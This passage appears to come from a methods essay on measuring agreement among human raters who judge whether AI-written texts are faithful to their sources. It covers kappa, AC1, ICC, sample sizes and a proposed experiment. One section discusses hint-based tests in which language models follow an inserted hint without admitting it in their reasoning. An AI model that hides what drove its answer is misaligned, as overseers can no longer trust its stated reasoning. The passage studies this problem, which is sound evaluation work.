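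That assumption makes a large difference when raters ignore the source. Suppose two people never open the help page and each mark a random 97% of replies as faithful. They will agree on about 94.2% of them. Their kappa will be about 0, but their AC1 will be about 0.94, the same as for the two raters in the table. A high AC1 on skewed labels therefore doesn't show that the raters read the source.

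AC1 also needs its own scale of interpretation. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values and that Landis and Koch's labels are inappropriate for them, but researchers still use those labels. For example, *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding events and objects in videos, reports AC1 for quality checks by a second annotator and describes values from 0.782 to 0.947 as "substantial to near-perfect". The lowest value came from surgical videos, where the annotators agreed on 83% of decisions. If each decision was a simple accept or reject, an AC1 of 0.782 with 83% agreement implies a Fleiss's kappa of only about 0.1 to 0.3.

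The choice of coefficient can change which data seem least reliable. *ViDoRe V3* (2026) had people rate how relevant pages were to a query, after a model had removed most of the irrelevant ones. Overall, alpha was 0.469 and AC2, a weighted version of AC1, was 0.760. French financial documents had a lower alpha than energy documents (0.320 against 0.463) but a higher AC2 (0.736 against 0.714). A team that planned to retrain its raters on the weaker of these two subjects would choose financial documents if it used alpha and energy documents if it used AC2.

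### When the texts are too alike

Even without a dominant label, agreement coefficients fall when the items differ little. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) uses expert ratings of how well students handled practice conversations. These ratings don't measure whether a text kept to its source, but the statistical problem is the same.

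In one set of recordings, medical students advised an actor playing a vaccine-hesitant parent. Four experts scored the students from 1 to 5. All four rated the same five sessions, and two of them rated a sixth, which gives 31 pairs of ratings. The two scores in a pair were identical 42% of the time and within one point 94% of the time, yet alpha was 0.24. On larger sets of sessions with two ratings each, the ICC was 0.77 to 0.85.

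Hallmen and André attribute the low alpha to the narrow range of the six sessions. Writing out the ICC as a formula shows how this happens:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from rater error)

If rater error has a variance of 0.5 and the sessions' true quality has a variance of 1.5, the ICC is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. If the same raters, with the same error variance, rate sessions whose true quality has a variance of only 0.15, the ICC falls to 0.15 / 0.65 = 0.23.

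Another set of recordings fits this explanation. Four school counselling experts rated 24 conversations between trainee teachers and parents. Their scores matched exactly 47% of the time and fell within one point 97% of the time. Those rates are barely better than for the vaccination sessions, but the alpha of 0.52 is more than twice as high. However, these experts used a four-point scale, which makes scores within one point of each other more common, and six vaccination sessions are too few to rule out chance.

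The 94% agreement within one point is not strong evidence of good agreement either, because most scores in the study were 3s and 4s. Two people guessing at random between those scores would always be within one point, and would give the same score about half the time. Agreement within one point is informative only if the report also shows how widely the scores were spread.

A wide range of reply quality raises the coefficient. If a team tested its raters on a batch in which half the replies copy the help page and half are nonsense, the coefficient would be close to 1, but it would not show whether the raters agree on replies that change "most messages" to "all messages". To find out how stable their labels are, organisers need a test batch with the same mix of easy and hard cases as the real work.

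### One rater or an average of several

The 24 teacher conversations also show how averaging raises a coefficient. The ICC for a single expert was 0.53, while for the average of all four it was 0.82. The Spearman-Brown formula connects the two. If r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters averaged, the reliability of the average is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With four raters and r = 0.53, the formula gives 2.12 / 2.59 = 0.82, which matches the published figure. The earlier estimates of single-rater ICCs for the PDSQI-9 used the same formula, solved for r.

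| Reliability of one rater | Average of 2 | Average of 4 | Average of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The right figure to quote depends on how the project makes its labels. If four people score every text and the project publishes the average, 0.82 applies. If four people divide the texts between them and each text gets one score, the labels are only as reliable as a single rater's scores. Hallmen and André's main dataset has one expert's score per session, so they use 0.53 when they estimate how well any model could predict the teachers' scores.

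They take the square root of the ICC as a rough guide to the highest correlation a model could reach with noisy scores, which gives 0.73 here. By the same reasoning, the alpha of 0.01 for the Danish encyclopedia may not be a fair estimate of one rater's reliability. If it were, the average of three raters would have a reliability of about 0.03, and its correlation with anything else should rarely exceed 0.17. Yet Hussain and Nielbo report a rank correlation of 0.59 between the averaged human scores and a language-model judge.

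The averaged scores are probably more informative than the alpha suggests. A consistently harsh rater or an unweighted calculation could have lowered alpha without much effect on the ranking. The individual ratings would show whether this happened.

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. One rater overlooks a claim, another misreads a different one, and the average moves closer to the right score. A majority vote has a similar effect on yes/no labels. If three raters each label 80% of replies correctly and err independently, their majority vote will be correct for about 90%.

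A majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that the raters share, like the three golf followers' reliance on outside knowledge. If all three are wrong about the same 20% of replies, the majority is still right about only 80%.

A high ICC doesn't rule out shared errors either. The formula can't separate real differences between texts from differences that the raters wrongly agree about, so it counts both as reliability. The screened freelancers in STORYSUMM had a kappa of 0.85 on sentences but missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries in the expanded answer key.

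### Before and after discussion

Discussion changes the coefficient more directly. Suppose two raters each call half of 100 replies faithful and agree on 80, for a kappa of 0.60. They then discuss the other 20, settle 15 and discard the five they can't resolve. They now agree on all 95 remaining replies, so their kappa is 1.

The final labels may well be better than the first ones, but the kappa is 1 only because the raters discussed their disagreements until they had resolved them all. They will again disagree on about 20 of the next 100 replies, because neither the guideline nor their reading of it has changed.

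Only the 0.60 figure measures what the protocol (the written instructions and the training) achieves when people apply it alone. It predicts what a new batch will look like and how much work adjudication will take. A reader who saw only the SummEval experts' second-round alpha of 0.71, and not the 0.41 from the first round, would expect far too much agreement from three new experts given the same instructions.

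To find out how stable its final labels are, a project that always adjudicates needs a second pair of raters to label the same replies and hold their own discussion. It can then compare the two pairs' final labels.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described in social media comments, reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 side by side, all calculated before its two annotators resolved their differences. For some tasks kappa was exactly 0 because one annotator had used only one label, as Rater H did in the eleven-rater study's Korean group. A reader who saw only kappa would assume that the annotators were guessing, while AC1 alone would not show that one of them had never used the second label.

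### What a report should include

A reader needs at least seven facts to interpret an agreement figure:

- **Raw agreement.** The share of items on which the raters matched, before any correction for chance.
- **Label frequencies.** How often each rater used each label. For two raters and a yes/no question, the four counts in the first table are enough to recalculate kappa, AC1 or any similar coefficient.
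- **The coefficient and its weighting.** "Kappa" could mean Cohen's or Fleiss's, and on a five-point scale it may or may not give credit for near misses. The number of options matters too. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) report a kappa of 0.68 between two annotators on a yes/no scale and 0.54 on a five-level one.
- **An interval.** For 100 evenly split items with 94% agreement, the kappa of 0.88 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.97. The calculation has to treat the items as the sample, since 31 pairs of ratings from six sessions are not 31 independent observations.
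- **The unit.** Whether the raters matched on claims, sentences or whole texts.
- **The number of raters.** How many people labelled each item, how many took part in total, and whether the coefficient describes one rater or an average.
- **Timing.** Whether the raters had discussed the items, and how many items the researchers changed or discarded afterwards.

*CroissantMiner* (2026), which tests software that extracts descriptions of datasets from research papers, reports much of what a reader needs to interpret its agreement figures. Its annotators filled in 30 fields for each of 102 papers. It reports 9,595 ratings from 22 annotators, an AC1 for each field with a 95% interval, alongside alpha, and the share of fields that needed adjudication (4.6%). Its verbal labels could still mislead, because it credits Landis and Koch with a scale on which "substantial" starts at 0.8, when on their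 scale it starts at 0.61. The AC1 of 0.782 that *AnyGroundBench* calls substantial would be only "moderate" in *CroissantMiner*, so it is safer to compare the numbers than the labels.

Researchers should also record who gave each label. The annotation files for *VABench* contain only the number of votes for each answer, so nobody can check whether it was usually the same annotator who disagreed with the other two about whether a model had found the object.

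A report on the 100 chatbot replies could fit all seven facts into a short paragraph: "Two raters independently labelled 100 whole replies as faithful or unfaithful. Before any discussion, they agreed on 94 (95% interval 88% to 97%). Each labelled 97 replies faithful, and no reply was labelled unfaithful by both. Unweighted Cohen's kappa was −0.03, but the batch had too few unfaithful replies for a useful estimate."

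## Testing whether a practice stabilised the labels

Even a fully reported agreement figure doesn't show why the raters agreed. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety benchmark for mental-health chatbots, reports average chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between clinicians who had calibrated on its rubric. The psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues also had expertise, a rubric and a calibration session, but their single-rater ICCs stayed below 0.30. VERA-MH's developers had narrowed their questions, which may explain some of the gap. But the two studies also used different material and different agreement coefficients, so the gap can't be attributed to any one remedy.

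The main studies discussed so far have the same difficulty. In the table, "varied" means the researchers compared different versions of something, "fixed" means it was the same for everyone they compared, and "absent" means the study had none.

| Study | Expertise | Anchors | Calibration | Retest over time | Unit | Independent answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabbri and colleagues | Varied | Fixed | Absent, but experts revised scores | Absent | Fixed | Absent |
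| Subbiah and colleagues | Varied | Fixed | Absent, but authors discussed labels | Absent | Varied | Absent, key built from raters' labels |
| Krishna and colleagues (biomedical summaries) | Fixed | Scale changed with unit | Fixed | Absent | Varied | Absent |
| PDSQI-9 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Absent | Fixed | Absent |
| Jafari and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Absent | Fixed | Absent |
| Shin | Unclear | Unknown | Absent | Two raters, on different items | Fixed | Absent |

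Two of these studies compared raters with different expertise, but the groups also differed in other ways. Fabbri and colleagues' experts reached an alpha of 0.71, compared with 0.49 for crowd workers, but only after a revision round. Subbiah and colleagues' freelancers had a kappa of 0.85 when labelling sentences, while the authors had a kappa of 0.27 when labelling whole summaries. In Krishna and colleagues' study, the spread of scores narrowed when raters judged smaller units, but the scale changed too.

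None of the six studies compared the same rubric with and without anchors, or similar raters with and without calibration. The PDSQI-9's ICC of 0.867 and the psychiatrists' much lower figures both come from panels in which every rater had an anchored rubric and calibration. Shin's near-zero kappas come from a study that varied none of the stabilising practices.

### The closest existing experiments

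In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) kept the same raters and changed only whether they judged whole answers or individual sentences. Six doctors, in two groups of three, judged answers to patients' medical questions. Each doctor judged the same answers once each way, in alternating blocks. On medical correctness, agreement rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for sentences. These figures are Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options, so raw agreement rose from about 83% to more than 90%.

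Judging by sentence had the opposite effect on agreement about whether an answer was relevant, with kappa falling from 0.71 to about 0.3. A practice that helps with one question can therefore harm another, so an experiment about faithfulness labels has to use faithfulness questions. Correctness is closer to faithfulness than relevance is, but these doctors compared the answers with medical knowledge instead of a supplied source.

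The unit of judgement also changed the scores. The doctors gave physician-written answers 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when they judged each answer as a whole, and 0.99 when they judged it sentence by sentence. Without an independent answer key, we can't tell from the higher agreement which score was closer to the truth.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares several kinds of rater on easy and hard texts, though the raters did not judge faithfulness. Subject experts agreed 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled the same way, but only 60% of the time on texts the models labelled differently. Agreement among attentive non-experts fell by a similar amount. An experiment that used only easy texts could therefore make it seem that raters don't need help.

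*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) also compares experts, students and crowd workers, but only one expert labelled the expert dataset, so the study has no figure for agreement between experts. It also didn't test the effect of clearer guidelines.

### Eight groups on the same texts

The missing experiment would combine two kinds of rater, two rubrics and two calibration schedules, which makes eight groups:

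| | Bare rubric, calibrated once | Bare rubric, calibrated repeatedly | Anchored rubric, calibrated once | Anchored rubric, calibrated repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| Screened non-experts | Group 5 | Group 6 | Group 7 | Group 8 |

Every group labels the same texts, including some that need subject knowledge, such as summaries of patient records. Experts and non-experts first pass the same labelling test, so that they differ as little as possible in task skill and motivation. The organisers can randomly assign each person a rubric and a calibration schedule, but not expertise.

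The work should last about three months, because an afternoon is too short to measure the effect of repeated calibration. Some groups hold a calibration session every few weeks. The others spend the same amount of time practising individually, so that extra practice can't explain a difference between the groups. After about eight weeks, all raters receive some of their first texts again, mixed with new ones, without being told which are repeats.

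The next table shows four results that such an experiment could find for expertise and anchors, using invented kappas.

| What is true | Non-experts, bare | Non-experts, anchored | Experts, bare | Experts, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors help everyone | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Only expertise helps | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Anchors help only experts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
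| Either remedy is enough | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

A study that compares untrained crowd workers on a bare scale with experts on an anchored one covers only the first and last columns, which show the same rise from 0.50 to 0.65 in every row. A project relying on that result could pay for experts when anchors would have been enough, or write anchors that only experts can use.

If repeated calibration stabilises labels, the groups should start out level, and then the labels of raters who calibrated only once should drift from their first-week standard while the labels of those who kept calibrating stay stable. If this difference appeared only with anchored rubrics, the benefit of repeated calibration would depend on having written rules. If it appeared only with unanchored rubrics, good anchors would make the repeated sessions unnecessary.

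### Three outcomes to measure separately

The organisers need to measure how often raters agree with each other, how consistently each rater labels a text on seeing it again, and how many errors raters detect when the locations are already known. A practice can improve one of these measures and worsen another. For example, raters who learn together to ignore a missing "most" will agree more but detect fewer errors.

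Bologna and colleagues' results may be an example of such a conflict. Labelling each sentence separately improved agreement between doctors on correctness. But when doctors labelled the same answers again, they gave the same label 97.2% of the time for whole answers and only 86.4% for sentences. This is weak evidence, because each doctor relabelled only six answers. The 97.2% matches 35 of 36 judgements, so two more changed labels would have reduced it to about 92%.

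The organisers also need to count false alarms. Raters should mark the words they object to, because otherwise someone who rejects a text for a mistaken reason gets credit for an error they never noticed.

### Planting errors in texts

For source faithfulness, the organisers can make an answer key by changing a faithful text and recording the change. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, used a version of this method to build SummEdits. An annotator first confirmed that a summary was well written and matched its source. A language model then produced many slightly edited versions of the summary, and the same annotator labelled each one consistent, inconsistent or borderline.

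One original summary reported that the European Commission forced its staff to delete TikTok from their work devices. Changing "forced" to "instructed" left the summary consistent, while changing it to "not required" made it inconsistent. The harmless edits matter as much as the damaging ones because they show whether a rater is reacting to an error or to any unfamiliar wording.

The finished benchmark has 6,348 edited summaries from ten kinds of text, with inter-annotator agreement of 0.92. Laban and colleagues estimate human balanced accuracy at 90.9%. However, they had removed the borderline edits, the cases that anchors and calibration are supposed to settle. The labels also came from a person's judgement of each edit, so any mistakes in those judgements would be mistakes in the benchmark's labels.

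*SummExecEdit* (2024) extends the approach by asking language models to explain each inconsistency as well as detect it. The best detector was 73% accurate, while the best joint score for detection and explanation was 0.49 out of 1. These results came from different models, but the gap is still a reason to ask human raters to locate errors as well as detect them.

In the eight-group experiment, each rater should see only one version of a text, because comparing two versions would reveal the edit. The planted errors should include subtle ones, such as turning "most messages" into "messages", because the experiment can't distinguish the remedies if every group catches 98% of the errors. The organisers also need ordinary model outputs, since errors that models make on their own may be harder to spot than small edits.

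### Hints as an answer key for reasoning

Editing a model's explanation cannot plant an error in the model's internal process, and Shen and colleagues' raters had no record of that process to check explanations against. Inserted hints provide part of such a record.

*CoT Faithfulness Annotation Guidelines* gives the example "Who won the most medals in the 1988 Olympics? My professor said Michael Phelps." The hint is wrong and implausible, so a model that answers "Michael Phelps" almost certainly did so because of the hint. The researchers keep only answers like this. A step in the explanation counts as faithful if the model states or clearly implies that it is choosing the answer because of the hint. Just mentioning the professor isn't enough.

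A second variant of the guidelines uses problems with known intermediate steps. In one problem, a model starts at point A on a small graph, follows the lowest-weight arrow from each point, and stops when it reaches a point with no outgoing arrows. The correct route is A to C, C to B and B to D, so the researchers assume that a model answering "D" must have carried out those three steps. But only D and E have no outgoing arrows, so a model that guessed between them would be right half the time. A larger graph would make it safer to infer the steps from a correct answer.

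*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) introduces BonaFide, a benchmark built from tasks whose answers reveal necessary steps. It has 3,066 labelled chains of reasoning from ten models, and most automatic faithfulness metrics performed close to chance on it. Under the guidelines, which appear to come from the same project, a language model assigns the labels and people check their precision. This check finds wrong labels but not steps the model failed to label.

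Hint-based sets can also be badly unbalanced. According to *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), 889 of the 1,016 chains in its hint-based BonaFide set are unfaithful, so a rater who labelled every chain unfaithful would be right 87.5% of the time. The balance depends on the hint. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers found that R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

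Zaman and Srivastava's objection that an explanation that leaves out a hint may merely be incomplete also applies to the key. They drew repeated explanations from the same model and checked whether any of them mentioned the hint. When the hint was attributed to a professor, the share of cases in which at least one explanation mentioned it rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts for one small model. For two other kinds of hint, more attempts made little difference. Chance can therefore partly determine whether a single explanation leaves out a hint.

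More fundamentally, raters who use such a key check a text against a cause the researchers have already identified. They can learn to do this reliably, and the eight groups could be compared on it, but success wouldn't show that raters could judge explanations in ordinary use, where nobody knows the cause. The key also covers only the influence of one hint, not the rest of the model's process.

### How many texts?

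Suppose the organisers want to distinguish a kappa of 0.50 from one of 0.65. Each group has two raters and labels its own set of texts, and the two labels are equally common. Chance agreement is then 0.50, so kappa equals twice the raw agreement minus 1. If we treat each text as an independent trial in which the two raters either match or don't, kappa has a variance of approximately (1 − kappa²) / n for n texts.

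For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% significance test, the number of texts per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(1 − 0.50²) + (1 − 0.65²)] / (0.65 − 0.50)²

n = 7.84 × 1.3275 / 0.0225 ≈ 463

As a check, putting 463 back into the variance formula gives a standard error of the difference of the square root of 1.3275 / 463, or 0.0535. The expected difference of 0.15 is 2.80 times as large. The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, so the expected difference is 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, which gives an 80% probability of a significant result. The standard formula for comparing two percentages, applied to the equivalent raw agreements of 75% and 82.5%, gives a similar answer of 466.

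Many studies are far smaller. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 items about emotional support, and one weighted kappa was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.85. With 60 texts per group, the experiment above would detect the difference only about 17% of the time.

Using the same texts for every group reduces the number needed, because a hard text tends to divide raters in every group. If the correlation between two groups' matches were 0.3, about 325 texts would be enough. Unbalanced labels increase the number needed. If nine texts in ten were faithful, a version of the formula that allows for unbalanced labels gives about 1,300 per group, which is another reason to plant errors.

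### Why raters are harder to find than texts

Even with 463 labelled texts, one pair's agreement doesn't show how well another pair would agree after the same preparation. On Shin's yes/no question, kappa for pairs of English raters ranged from 0.146 to 0.583.

Suppose that rater pairs prepared in the same way have true kappas with a standard deviation of 0.10. With one pair in each of two groups, the organisers would detect a real difference of 0.15 less than 20% of the time, however many texts the pairs labelled, so they need more pairs.

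The eight-group design helps because each comparison uses all eight groups. To test anchors, for example, the organisers compare the four groups that have them with the four that don't. Testing whether anchors help experts more than non-experts is harder because it requires comparing two uncertain differences. The table gives approximate requirements for an effect of 0.15.

| Question | Texts per pair | Pairs per group | Raters in total | Labels in total |
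|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one remedy help on average? | 463 | 2 | 32 | 14,816 |
| Does one remedy help on average? | 100 | 3 | 48 | 4,800 |
| Does one remedy help more with another? | 463 | 8 | 128 | 59,264 |
| Does one remedy help more with another? | 100 | 12 | 192 | 19,200 |

Adding 16 raters lets the organisers answer the first question with about a third as many labels, so they should use more raters and give each one fewer texts if they can recruit enough people. The doctors in CQA-Eval took about four minutes to judge a whole answer and earned $25 an hour. At those rates, the labelling would cost about $8,000 for the smallest design and $98,000 for the largest, before training or retests. But half the raters must be subject experts, and recruiting 96 specialists is likely to be harder than raising the money.

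These estimates are slightly optimistic for designs with few pairs. They also assume that the pairs are independent, so each group needs several panels that hold separate calibration meetings.

### Finding where the disagreement comes from

Generalisability theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can show which remedy is worth trying. It divides the variance in a set of ratings according to its sources:

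- **Item.** Some texts really are more faithful than others. This is the variation that the labels are meant to capture.
- **Rater.** One person is stricter than another on every text.
- **Occasion.** All the raters become stricter or more lenient together.
- **Item × rater.** Two people disagree about particular texts, and each would give the same label again.
- **Rater × occasion.** One person's standard moves while another's stays the same.
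- **Item × occasion.** All the raters change their minds about the same text.
- **Residual.** This covers everything else, including lapses of attention.

Here are invented figures for four projects. Occasion and item × occasion are zero in all of them.

| Source of variance | Project A | Project B | Project C | Project D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Rater | 35 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
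| Item × rater | 10 | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Rater × occasion | 5 | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| Residual | 10 | 10 | 10 | 45 |

A single rating is equally dependable in every project, because real differences between texts account for 40 of the 100 units of variance in each. But the projects need different remedies. Project A has strict and lenient raters, so it needs either anchors that fix the boundaries between scores or a calibration session. In Project C, individual raters drift, so repeated calibration is the obvious choice.

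Project B's raters are each consistent, but they disagree with one another about particular texts. Experts may help if those texts require subject knowledge. If the texts can be read in two ways, the rubric needs a rule for choosing between them. Project D's raters are inconsistent with themselves, so the project may need shorter texts, smaller units or several raters per text. Having the same person label each text twice and averaging the results would raise dependability from 0.40 to 0.53 in Project D, but only to 0.43 in Project B.

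Which errors matter also depends on what the labels are for. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) uses two coefficients. The first counts all errors, and the second counts only those that affect how people compare with one another. If one rater scores every text in a single session and the project needs only a ranking, that rater's overall severity doesn't affect the result. In that case, the second coefficient is 0.67 for Projects A and C but 0.44 for B and D.

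Estimating these components also takes many raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the method to essay scores from seven AI raters but only two human raters. If rater severity is normally distributed, a 95% interval for its variance with two raters runs from about a fifth of the estimate to a thousand times it. With 16 raters, the interval runs from about half the estimate to 2.4 times it.

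The organisers of the eight-group experiment could estimate the variance components in each group and check whether each remedy reduces the component it targets. For example, anchors should reduce the rater component, and repeated calibration should reduce the rater × occasion component. For yes/no labels, they would need a version of the model designed for two categories, because the variance also depends on how common each label is.

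This analysis requires the retest. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), which applies the theory to automated essay scoring, notes that with one score per combination of conditions, the highest-order interaction can't be separated from error. With only one occasion, rater × occasion also merges into rater, and the residual merges into item × rater. Projects A and C would then both show 40 units for rater and 20 for the rest, while B and D would both show 10 and 50. The organisers of Project C could spend their budget on better anchors without discovering that their raters' standards were shifting.
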